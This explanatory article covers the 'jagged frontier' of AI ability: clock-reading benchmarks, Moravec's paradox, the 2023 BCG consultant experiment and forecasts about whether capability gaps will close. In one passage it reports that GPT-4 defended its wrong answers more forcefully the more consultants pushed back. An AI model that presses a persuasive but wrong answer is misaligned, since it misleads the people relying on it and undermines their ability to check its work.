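# The jagged frontier: why AI does well on some tasks and badly on similar ones, and what that means for using it

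## What the jagged frontier is and where the idea came from

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) can do and those it cannot. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, and sometimes AI can do a task that looks hard but not one that looks easier.

In summer 2025 Google's AI system Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold-medal score, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's limit of four and a half hours, according to *Technical Performance* (2026), part of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. In September 2025 Alek Safar released ClockBench, a set of 180 pictures of analogue clocks, and asked eleven AI models and five people to tell the time. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*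 (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best model 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for the people and an hour for the best model. That model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came from Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 8.4%, and changing how much reasoning the models did made little difference, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

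Newer models do much better. By September 2026 the top model on the ClockBench leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, read 66.7% of the faces correctly, against 90.7% for people. The gap had shrunk from about 76 points to 24 in a year. The human score comes from only five people, but this matters little because adults are known to be able to read clocks. In a June 2026 test in Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many picture problems that the best models of the year before could not, but their geometric reasoning was still about that of a young child.

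### Models, training, agents and benchmarks

All of these systems have a language model at their core, which is a program that learns to predict text, though current ones also take in pictures. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how a language model is trained. A training program shows the model a passage with the last word missing, and the model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons, to make the true next word more probable, and moves on to another passage. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion weights. The text comes from web pages,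 books, video transcripts and whatever else the developers can get. Nobody writes a rule for algebra or for telling the time. What the model learns depends on what the text contains and on what happens to help with prediction.

Developers call that stage pre-training. They then refine the model, in part by reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this method in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The reward can come from people who compare several answers and pick the best. It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests or a sum comes out at the right number. Developers call this second kind a verifiable reward and use it for tasks like maths and programming, where an answer is either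 correct or not. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, including those that produced the 2025 Olympiad results.

An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Someone who asks a chatbot one question sees one answer and can judge it. An agent may work through dozens of small tasks, some inside the frontier and some outside, before anyone checks the results.

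Most claims about what AI can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Examples include ClockBench and GSM8K, a collection of more than eight thousand school-level word problems. Benchmarks have known faults. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42% of GSM8K questions invalid. Test items also leak into the training text, so a model's training may have included the answers. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

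Exams written for people, such as the bar exam, can sample a handful of skills because a person who has those skills usually has the related ones too. Mitchell points out that in AI, skill at one thing is a poor guide to skill at similar things. An employer therefore learns less from a model passing the exam than from a graduate passing it.

### The definition

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and six colleagues posted in September 2023 after an experiment with management consultants. In that version, the frontier separates tasks that AI does easily from tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond its current ability. The later journal version puts more emphasis on the person using the AI, whose performance improves with AI help on tasks inside the frontier and gets worse with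 it on tasks outside. A drawing in the paper, which ChatGPT produced from the authors' prompts, uses a dashed line to show tasks that are equally difficult for people, some of them inside the frontier and others beyond it.

Under the journal definition, a task is inside the frontier if the AI of the day does it well enough to help, and outside if relying on the AI makes the result worse. The change of wording matters because the frontier now depends on what the worker does with the output as well as on what the AI can do, so testing the AI alone isn't enough to find it. An obviously wrong answer wastes a few seconds, but a persuasive wrong answer can leave the worker worse off than no answer at all. Because it takes this into account, the journal definition is more useful for anyone deciding whether to use AI on a piece of work.

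Dell'Acqua and colleagues give several reasons why workers cannot simply look up where the boundary lies. Language models have abilities that nobody deliberately built into them, and new versions bring more, so the boundary keeps moving. Their wrong answers can be as plausible as their right ones. Developers offered no guidance on how best to use the models, so people learned by trial and error and from tips on online forums. The boundary can also run through a single assignment, so a consultant can get excellent help with one step and bad help with the next.

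### Ability, unevenness and predictability

People who talk about jaggedness often conflate three properties of an AI system. Average ability is how well the system does across many tasks. Unevenness, or jaggedness in the strict sense, is how much its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Predictability is how well someone can tell beforehand whether it will succeed at a particular task.

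Two assistants each do the same ten tasks, which people find equally hard. Assistant A does every task to 70% of a professional's standard. Assistant B does seven perfectly and fails the other three outright. Their averages are identical, but only B is jagged. With the same average and the same jaggedness, B is more useful if people can predict which tasks it will fail. If its three failures all involve reading pictures and the staff know this, they can do those tasks themselves and get seven perfect pieces of work from B. If nobody can see a pattern in the failures, somebody has to check all ten tasks, and much of the benefit is lost.

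A pocket calculator is about as jagged as a machine can be, since it does arithmetic better than anyone and can do nothing else, but its limits don't surprise people.

A high average score also doesn't show whether a model can do a given job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. This result alone doesn't show jaggedness, because a model could fall a little short on every task.

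### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The observation that what is hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa, is much older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving for so long that people do both without noticing any effort, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec argued that reasoning feels hard because people are not yet very good at it, so a machine does not need to be very good to match them.

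*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two examples. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which is hard for a person to do mentally. Marking out each cat in a photograph is easy for a person, but software couldn't do it as well until the 2010s.

It is unclear whether Moravec's paradox is a law or just a set of striking examples. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it empirically, and that it actually describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. He has a point, since many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, but don't make good anecdotes. Narayanan concludes that the paradox cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI.

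Evidence from language models gives that doubt some support. The failures with clocks do look like Moravec's paradox, since they combine weak perception with strong reasoning. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave generating ideas as an example of a surprising strength of AI and basic maths as a surprising weakness of some models, even though arithmetic was the first thing computers mastered. The jagged frontier is therefore a looser claim than Moravec's. It means that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, without specifying whether the task will be easier or harder for AI.

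Andrej Karpathy may well have coined the phrase "jagged intelligence", but the idea and the adjective were in print before he used it. Many accounts of the idea nevertheless begin with Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, and the Indian Express credits him with coining the phrase. He used it in a social media post on 25 July 2024 to describe how leading models could solve complex maths problems but still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. The working paper was ten months old by then. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) reproduces the replies. Mollick responded within three minutes with a link to the paper, and twenty minutes later Karpathy wrote that he was doubting himself and that maybe he had come across it. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired the phrase, though Karpathy's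 "maybe" is the only direct evidence for that.

Karpathy compared AI with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he wrote, are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. People have weak spots too, but everyone learns roughly where to expect them from a lifetime around other people.

The word then spread to company executives and official reports, and its meaning shifted a little. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, an interview from June 2025, Google's chief executive uses the term "AJI", or artificial jagged intelligence. He contrasts it with AGI, artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Pichai used the new term because, in his view, AI shows glimpses of remarkable ability but AGI is obviously still far off. He expected AGI to arrive slightly after 2030. Dell'Acqua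 and colleagues had described a boundary that workers run into, and Karpathy had described a trait of the models. Pichai's AJI sounds more like a stage in AI's development, which implies that AI will move past it.

By February 2026 the word "jagged" had appeared in the *International AI Safety Report*, which was guided by an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues use it to describe the capabilities of leading systems and make no forecast with it. They report that these systems give expert-level answers in science and mathematics but have trouble counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. The counting example may have been going out of date within four months, given how well Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did on pictures that June.

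There are three main views of what this unevenness means. The first is that better models will close the gaps, as they have been closing the gap on clocks. The second is that the gaps come from how developers build and train these systems, and that important ones will last even as average performance improves. The third is that the gaps are a problem mainly because people do not know where they are, and their size is secondary.

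## The 2023 experiment with management consultants

The experiment behind the term took place in May and June 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old. *Organization Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). Both versions describe the same 758 consultants, but some of the numbers differ. The best-known one, a gain in quality of more than 40% in the working paper, is smaller in the journal.

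### Who took part, and under what conditions

The participants all worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that hires around 1% of its applicants. They made up about 7% of its consultants at the "individual contributor" level. All had volunteered. They were early in their careers, so more experienced managers might have behaved differently.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 385 consultants to plan the launch of a new shoe and 373 to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers an individual baseline.

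Within each arm, the researchers also randomly assigned consultants to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a set of videos and documents on how to prompt it well. GPT-4 was then the most capable model available, and consultants used it on a company platform that worked much like ChatGPT and logged every prompt and reply. Of those with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once. Because the groups were random, a difference between them within an arm comes from the AI or the prompting overview rather than from the sort of person who likes using AI.

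People in an experiment may not try very hard, so this one offered incentives. Participants who made an honest effort earned a credit towards their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost it, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. They had little to gain from rushing, because BCG ignores how many hours a piece of work took when it rates its staff, as long as the work arrives on time. "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" acknowledges that the results may not carry over to jobs that reward speed, such as call centre work and piecework.

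BCG hosted the study, collected the data, and employed three of the nine authors. According to BCG, its academic colleagues did the analysis.

### The two tasks

The shoe launch had 18 parts and a 90-minute limit. The consultants had to think of at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, pick the best, describe a prototype, divide the footwear market into segments, write slogans, plan a focus group and draft a press release. The last part was an outline for a magazine article of about 2,500 words on the whole process. An executive at a leading footwear company confirmed that the list covered almost every step from idea to launch. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 did this kind of work well from simple prompts. MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10, three students to each answer, without knowing who had used AI.

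The brand case was based on the business cases that BCG uses in job interviews. The chief executive of Kleding, an invented company, wants to know which of three brands to invest in to increase revenue: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that chose a brand, defended the choice and suggested how to improve the brand.

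The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. A consultant who read the two together would choose a different brand from the one GPT-4 recommended, even though the researchers' test prompt had given GPT-4 both the interviews and the data. BCG describes the case as complex enough to ensure that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Ethan Mollick, one of the authors, writes in *centaurs and cyborgs* that the answer would be "wrong, but convincing". BCG consultants marked each note as right or wrong.

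These are the averages for each group:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe launch: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

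### The gains on the shoe launch

GPT-4 alone raised grades on the shoe work by 29.9%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised them by 33.9%. The test statistics in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would have a higher average grade than a randomly chosen consultant without AI about 93 times in 100. For a consultant who also had the overview, the figure is 98 in 100.

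The AI users also completed about 12% more of the 18 parts than the others, who completed 82% of them. The difference is about ten percentage points, or slightly under two parts. The AI users reached the last part about 25% sooner. Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, and the group without AI took 84 minutes on average to reach the last part. Many in that group must have been short of time, which may explain some of the gap in quality.

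The working paper reported quality gains of 38% and 42.5%, which is where "more than 40%" comes from. Two people graded each answer for that version, and three did for the journal. Neither version explains the change, but the different set of grades is the likely cause, because the consultants' answers were the same. With the journal's grades, the gain for the overview group fell from 1.75 points to 1.48, and the average without AI rose from 4.10 to 4.375. Both changes lower the percentage, and the smaller point gain accounts for most of the drop.

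The size of the gain depends a good deal on who graded the work. When the researchers also tried GPT-4 as a grader, the gains were 17% and 19%. To address the objection that such grades are subjective, they recruited design students with experience in footwear. Five of them rated the creativity of the shoe ideas one at a time, in random order, with instructions to ignore spelling and grammar. In their ratings, the AI users scored only 11.7% and 14% higher. Three of the five then helped grade all 18 parts, and the gains in those grades were 1.61 and 1.75 points over an average of 4.50, or about 36% and 39%.

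Every set of graders preferred the work done with AI, so the direction of the result is about as secure as one experiment can make it. The researchers take the agreement as strong evidence that AI text does not systematically fool graders. The smaller gain for single ideas weakens that evidence a little. It isn't surprising, because those graders judged only creativity, but it suggests that much of the improvement lay in how the consultants developed and presented their ideas. Presentation is a large part of writing slogans and press releases anyway.

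### Whether AI evened out the differences in skill

Consultants who had scored lower on the baseline task improved more. In the working paper, the bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%, each measured against that half's own baseline score. People often cite this as evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

The contrast between the two halves is probably exaggerated. People who score in the bottom half on a single half-hour task do so partly by chance, and will tend to do better on the next one with or without GPT-4. This regression to the mean should be strong here, because baseline scores weakly predicted later work. One extra point on the baseline went with only about 0.17 of a point more on the shoe launch. A fairer test would compare each half with people who had the same baseline scores and no AI.

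BCG also reports that GPT-4 brought the consultants' scores much closer together than they had been on the baseline task. But in the journal's human grades for the shoe launch, scores varied slightly more among the AI users than among the others. The standard deviations were 0.61 with GPT-4 alone, 0.52 with GPT-4 plus the overview, and 0.45 without AI. Weaker and stronger consultants both gained in the experiment, but it is much less clear that the gap between them closed.

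### Copying, and more similar ideas

Most of the consultants with GPT-4 changed little of what it gave them. For each answer on the shoe launch, the working paper calculates a "retainment" score:

retainment = 1 − (edits ÷ length)

Here "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the most similar of GPT-4's replies, and "length" is the number of characters in the longer of the two texts. The score ranges from 0, when every character is different, to 1, when the consultant copied a reply exactly. The most common average was about 0.87, which a consultant could get by pasting in a reply and changing a few words.

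On this task, consultants who copied more from GPT-4 tended to get better grades. BCG found that for every 10% by which a consultant's work departed from GPT-4's draft, the consultant ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality. This is only a correlation, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that the measure of copying doesn't distinguish between someone who pastes in GPT-4's first reply without thinking and someone who spends twenty minutes getting GPT-4 to improve its reply before pasting it in.

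All this copying also made the AI users' ideas more alike, and BCG puts the loss of diversity at 41%. The grades don't reflect this loss because each consultant was graded separately. It matters to a firm that asks fifty people for shoe ideas in the hope of getting fifty different ones, though not to a firm that wants only one decent idea.

### The losses on the brand case

Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants (109 of 129) chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% (84 of 119) of those who had GPT-4 and 60% (75 of 125) of those who had GPT-4 and the overview.

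About 65% of the consultants in the two AI groups combined were right, 19 percentage points below the 84.5% in the group without AI. The abstract of the journal version mistakenly gives this as "19% less likely", but a 19% fall from 84.5% would leave about 68%. The relative fall is 23%, the figure that BCG uses. This means that, on balance, access to GPT-4 led nearly one in four of the consultants who would have found the right brand by themselves to get it wrong. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 35%.

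Having access to GPT-4 hurt performance on the case more than being new to BCG did. Consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less did about 12 points worse than their colleagues, after controlling for the AI conditions. BCG reports that even among consultants with the best baseline scores, performance fell by 17% with GPT-4.

Most consultants who used GPT-4 still got the case right, even though its first answer was wrong. They could do so by trusting their own reading of the interviews or, as BCG points out, by prompting GPT-4 to analyze the problem more carefully. The working paper describes two styles among those who succeeded. "Centaurs" gave some parts of the work to GPT-4 and did the rest themselves. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout, sometimes within a single sentence. The researchers had not yet measured whether either style worked better, so neither is a proven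 method.

The AI users also finished sooner. Participants could hand in their note at any point within the hour allowed, and on average they took 31 minutes with GPT-4 and 26 with GPT-4 and the overview, compared with 38 without AI. The AI users therefore had about half the hour left to check their work. In MIT Sloan's summary of the study, Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Checking the answers by arguing with the chatbot might not have helped. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which 72 BCG consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers, and the more they pushed back, the harder it defended those answers.

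### Wrong answers that read better

BCG consultants and business students also graded how coherent and persuasive each note was, without knowing which brand was correct. Using GPT-4 raised these grades by 17.9%, and using it with the overview raised them by 25.1%. Grades rose for both right and wrong answers.

Wrong notes written with AI seem to have read better than correct notes written without it. Without AI, correct notes averaged 5.95 for coherence and wrong notes averaged 5.33. GPT-4 added between 1.4 and 1.8 points to the wrong notes, bringing them to about 7. The estimate is loose because only 20 people without AI got the case wrong. But in this experiment, a manager who judged the notes by the quality of the argument would have had a good chance of preferring the wrong advice.

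The brand case is also the study's best evidence that the frontier is jagged. Consultants with AI chose the right brand less often than those without it, but argued better for their choice in the same note, so choosing the brand was outside the frontier and writing up the case for it was inside. Comparing the brand case with the shoe launch gives weaker evidence, because the two tasks involved different people, different kinds of grading and different rules about finishing early. The claim that they were equally hard also rests mostly on the judgement of the people who designed them.

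### Whether the training made things worse

On the brand case, participants who received the prompting overview did worse than those who didn't, with a drop of 24.5 points compared with 13.9. The overview should have helped, since BCG describes it as about half an hour of training that showed participants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned them not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem.

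The experiment is weak evidence that training people to use AI makes them trust it too much. BCG suggests that the training may have made participants overconfident, but the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. If 13 more of the 125 people with the overview had picked the right brand, the difference would have disappeared. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about one percentage point in the overview's favour to about 22 points against it.

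The evidence that the overview failed to protect people is much stronger, since the gap between the overview group and the group without AI is far too large to be due to chance. Even after a half-hour course with an explicit warning, 40% of the overview group got the case wrong.

The overview could plausibly have done harm in the other arm by encouraging consultants to copy GPT-4's text. On the shoe launch, those who had the overview copied more than those who only had GPT-4, and copying went with higher grades. The same habit would have done damage in the other arm, but the retainment analysis in the working paper covers the shoe launch, so this remains a guess.

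### What one failing task can show

Only one task was outside the frontier, and it was there because GPT-4 failed it. The researchers tested their tasks in advance and adjusted them several times until each was on the intended side. They call the single outside task "an inherent limitation", and it affects how to interpret the 19 points.

The Kleding results measure how much harm a tool does when it gives a wrong and convincing answer, but not how often consultants meet such a task. If one assignment in fifty were like the Kleding case, giving everyone GPT-4 would add about four wrong recommendations per thousand assignments, and the gains on everything else might easily be worth it. If it were one in five, GPT-4 would add about 39, and the firm should think hard. The experiment is equally compatible with both rates. For the same reason, nobody can subtract the loss on the Kleding case from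 the gain on the shoe launch to get an overall effect of AI on consulting.

The working paper, "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier," reports that it was difficult to find a task on which skilled people would consistently beat GPT-4, and Mollick makes the same point in his post. This suggests that such cases were uncommon even in 2023 among self-contained tasks of an hour or so. It is weaker evidence about ordinary consulting work, where the information is messier and nobody has put it all into two files.

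The main finding of the second arm is that quite a few skilled consultants, with a bonus at stake and working on the kind of problem their firm hires them to solve, did not notice that GPT-4's answer was wrong. Choosing a task that GPT-4 fails did not guarantee this result, because the consultants could have ignored GPT-4, and most of them were able to solve the case without it.

The researchers preregistered the study, which means they lodged their plan with an outside body before collecting data so that they could not pick outcomes afterwards to suit the results. The plan covered the design, the outcomes and the main analyses but, as the researchers acknowledge, not the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. This does not weaken the measured effects, but it means that the frontier is an interpretation of two results, and the experiment did not test it against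 other interpretations. A sceptic could say the study shows only that good advice helps people and bad advice hurts them. Showing more than that would require many tasks, chosen without knowing how well the AI does on them, and people's own ratings of how hard each one is.

### The brand case and later models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Kleding case on a later model, so the 19-point figure is known only for a model from spring 2023. BCG (2024) ran another experiment, with 480 consultants, but it used data-science tasks and still relied on GPT-4.

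The case has probably moved inside the frontier since then. GPT-4 could get the right answer when a user made it reason more carefully, and current models reason at length without being asked. It would be surprising if the spreadsheet still misled the best models of late 2026, although a jagged frontier implies that some failures will be surprising.

The closest substitutes for a rerun are benchmarks of similar work. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase requires a model to find requirements hidden across several source files, use the correct evidence and reach the right conclusions. It grades presentation separately, which is sensible given what happened with the coherence of the Kleding notes. Claude Fable 5 leads that benchmark, at an average cost of more than $31 per task. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests models on business cases and is less encouraging.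 Leading models already score high on its standard measure, but producing a complete answer is still much harder for them. The much larger Claude Fable 5 did hardly any better than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both benchmarks test the AI alone, so they don't measure whether people would catch its mistakes. Giving the old case to a new model wouldn't help if the model now picks the right brand, because there would be no mistake to catch. Researchers would need a new task that the new model gets wrong and people get right, and finding one was already hard with GPT-4.

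## The view that the gaps will close as AI improves

One of the strongest statements of this view is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He writes that as developers add computing power and training tasks, AI gets predictably better at essentially every mental skill they can measure. He says that if this continues, which is not certain, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years.

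Amodei also explains how particular gaps close. Developers measure what each new model is good and bad at, and customers report more weaknesses after launch. Developers then collect tasks that show a weakness and train the next model on them. Early image generators often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed the technology would always have such faults. Amodei says that "pretty much every such weakness gets addressed quickly", often within a few months.

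### Limits that AI has since overcome

Mathematics provides the best evidence for this view. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely count to five in 2019. Amodei recalls that AI still struggled with elementary school arithmetic at the start of 2023.

Models mastered competition mathematics much sooner than experts expected. When researchers released MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school contests, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. A computer science PhD student who didn't particularly like maths scored 40%. The paper that introduced the benchmark warned that making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach strong results, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. That August, professional forecasters estimated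 the best score for June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, far above the top of their range. By 2024 the best models scored above 90%, and a year later models reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad.

The MATH paper's warning was arguably half right, because the method that improved models' maths was new but very simple. Aschenbrenner says that models were much worse at maths than they could have been until people had them work through problems step by step.

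AI then improved at research mathematics in 2026. In January, Amodei wrote only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. Later that year, OpenAI published new results on questions that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to settle for years, in fields such as complexity theory, geometry and cryptography.

AI has followed the same pattern on science questions. In 2024 the best model that Aschenbrenner cites scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions, while people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected models to master the benchmark within a generation or two. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, count graduate-level science among the areas where AI has passed the expert level since 2023. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, says AI has steadily caught up with people at recognising faces,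 producing language and working out what others are thinking. By Moravec's reasoning, those skills should have been among the hardest for machines.

This record is a reason to doubt that any particular current failure is permanent. It is weaker evidence that every gap will close, because most of the listed failures became famous, which gave developers a strong reason to fix them. Margondai and colleagues also describe the tasks on which AI outperformed the experts as bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate. Developers are less likely to work as hard on a weakness that no benchmark measures and few customers notice.

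### A fixed human level and a rising AI

Even at skills where AI improves slowly, it can still overtake people if human ability stays the same. The writer Tomas Pueyo made this argument in a popular drawing, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes. A circle represents everything people can do, and a small, irregular blob inside it represents AI. As the blob grows, some parts stick out well past the circle while other parts of the circle remain uncovered. In the last stage, which Pueyo labels AGI, the blob covers the whole circle and extends far beyond it.

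Ethan Mollick discusses the drawing in *The Shape of AI*, on his blog One Useful Thing. Pueyo's view is that people's collective abilities are mostly fixed, while AI's are growing rapidly. AI might end up better than any person at running a vending machine, even if it is always worse at that than at other things.

If every skill keeps improving, AI will eventually match people on all of them, but this could take a long time, and the AI may not become any less uneven. Suppose people score 100 on each of two skills. An AI scores 90 on the first and gains 20 points a year, and it scores 40 on the second and gains 5 points a year. It matches people on the first skill after six months and on the second after 12 years. By then people no longer do better on either skill, but the AI's scores are 330 and 100, so the difference between them has grown from 50 points to 230.

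The claim that jaggedness itself will disappear also requires weak skills to improve faster than strong ones. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner argues that AI may well stay jagged even if it eventually becomes better than people at most or all things. Unevenness above the human level hardly matters to an employer who wants to know whether AI can do a job alone, but the employer in the example would first have to deal with 12 years of unevenness.

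Some skills might also stop improving. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, redrew Pueyo's picture with AI as a star whose spikes get longer while the valleys between them stay deep, so that it never covers the circle. Mollick suggests that memory could be one of these lasting weaknesses. In late 2025 he wrote that language models did not permanently learn from new tasks, and that this had improved very little. The two drawings only illustrate what Pueyo and Fraser expect, so we would need to measure the weak skills over time to tell which is right.

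The human level is also not fixed for every task. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Arvind Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss what it would mean for AI to run a company successfully. Success depends on having an edge over rivals, and Cotra points out that those rivals would be people with AI helping them. In competitive work, the level an AI has to reach on its own therefore rises as AI improves, which isn't true of tasks like reading a clock or proving a theorem.

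### The drop-in remote worker

Employers usually have to reorganise work around a new tool, which slows its spread. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that capable enough AIs would avoid this problem because employers could simply "drop them in", much like new remote employees. They would message colleagues, use the company's software, and work alone on big projects for the equivalent of weeks. Weaker models would need a lot of tedious integration work, which he called "schlep". He thought the more capable AIs might arrive before firms had finished integrating the weaker ones, in which case the economic effects could come as a sudden jump.

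Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He extended the trend to an automated AI researcher, a level he thought AI could plausibly reach by 2027. Toner calls his chart the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to go away. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this kind of linear progression because they expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others.

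Aschenbrenner knew that GPT-4 was uneven, but he thought the "raw intelligence" was mostly there and that the model was "hobbled" in ways developers could fix. GPT-4 could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, and could manage only short exchanges. Developers have since dealt with many of the handicaps he listed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes models that reason, operate computers and carry out research projects.

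Long-term memory, also on the list, is important to this argument, and Mollick still considered it a weakness at the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes into the job, who becomes useful after a month of learning how the company works. He hoped models could make up for that month by taking in a very large amount of text at once. Whether that is enough probably depends on how much of the job is written down.

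The remote-worker argument doesn't show that the gaps will close. By definition, an AI that can do everything a remote worker does has no gaps in remote work, so the argument is about how fast employers would adopt such an AI if it existed.

Amodei is more cautious on that question than Aschenbrenner was. He thinks AI with the skills and tools to outperform any person at remote work could be one to two years away, or considerably further. But he accepts that some firms will take years to adopt it, which is why he warns that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He expects slow adoption to "merely buy us time", because start-ups will either help older firms use AI or take their business.

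Forecasts for 2027 also vary among people who take the idea seriously. A 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. One reader thought even this was far too high and offered to bet against it.

### AI that repairs its own weak spots

If AI could do AI research, it could work on its own remaining weaknesses. Aschenbrenner imagined automated engineers "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". He thought millions of them could plausibly make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

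Leaders of AI laboratories now say that AI may soon build its own successors. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. In June his co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI could soon "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors", as Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet do this and that the outcome is "not inevitable". In September Pachocki wrote of "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue until AI improves itself. On the same day, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

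Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, went further in a November video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed. Brown expects Claude to be able to discover "compute multipliers", which are ways to get more out of the same computing power, "entirely by itself". These people know more than outsiders about what the next models can do, but they also have products to sell, and Brown was selling shares.

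An AI that improves itself will not necessarily repair its weak spots. One of Brown's multipliers might let a developer use 25 units of computing power to train a model that used to take 100. The developer could then use the saving to train a stronger model, but it might still be weak in the same places. To repair a weak spot, an AI researcher would have to notice it, collect tasks that expose it, find a way to grade the answers, and check that the improvement carries over to real work. Grading is probably the hardest step in areas like business strategy, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was good.

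Pachocki himself says that current methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. An AI that did research using those methods would make the unevenness worse, at least at first. To close the gaps, it would have to invent better methods, and its own research abilities are uneven too. In OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

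People also choose which weaknesses to work on. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused on this, but the company puts automated AI research and safety first.

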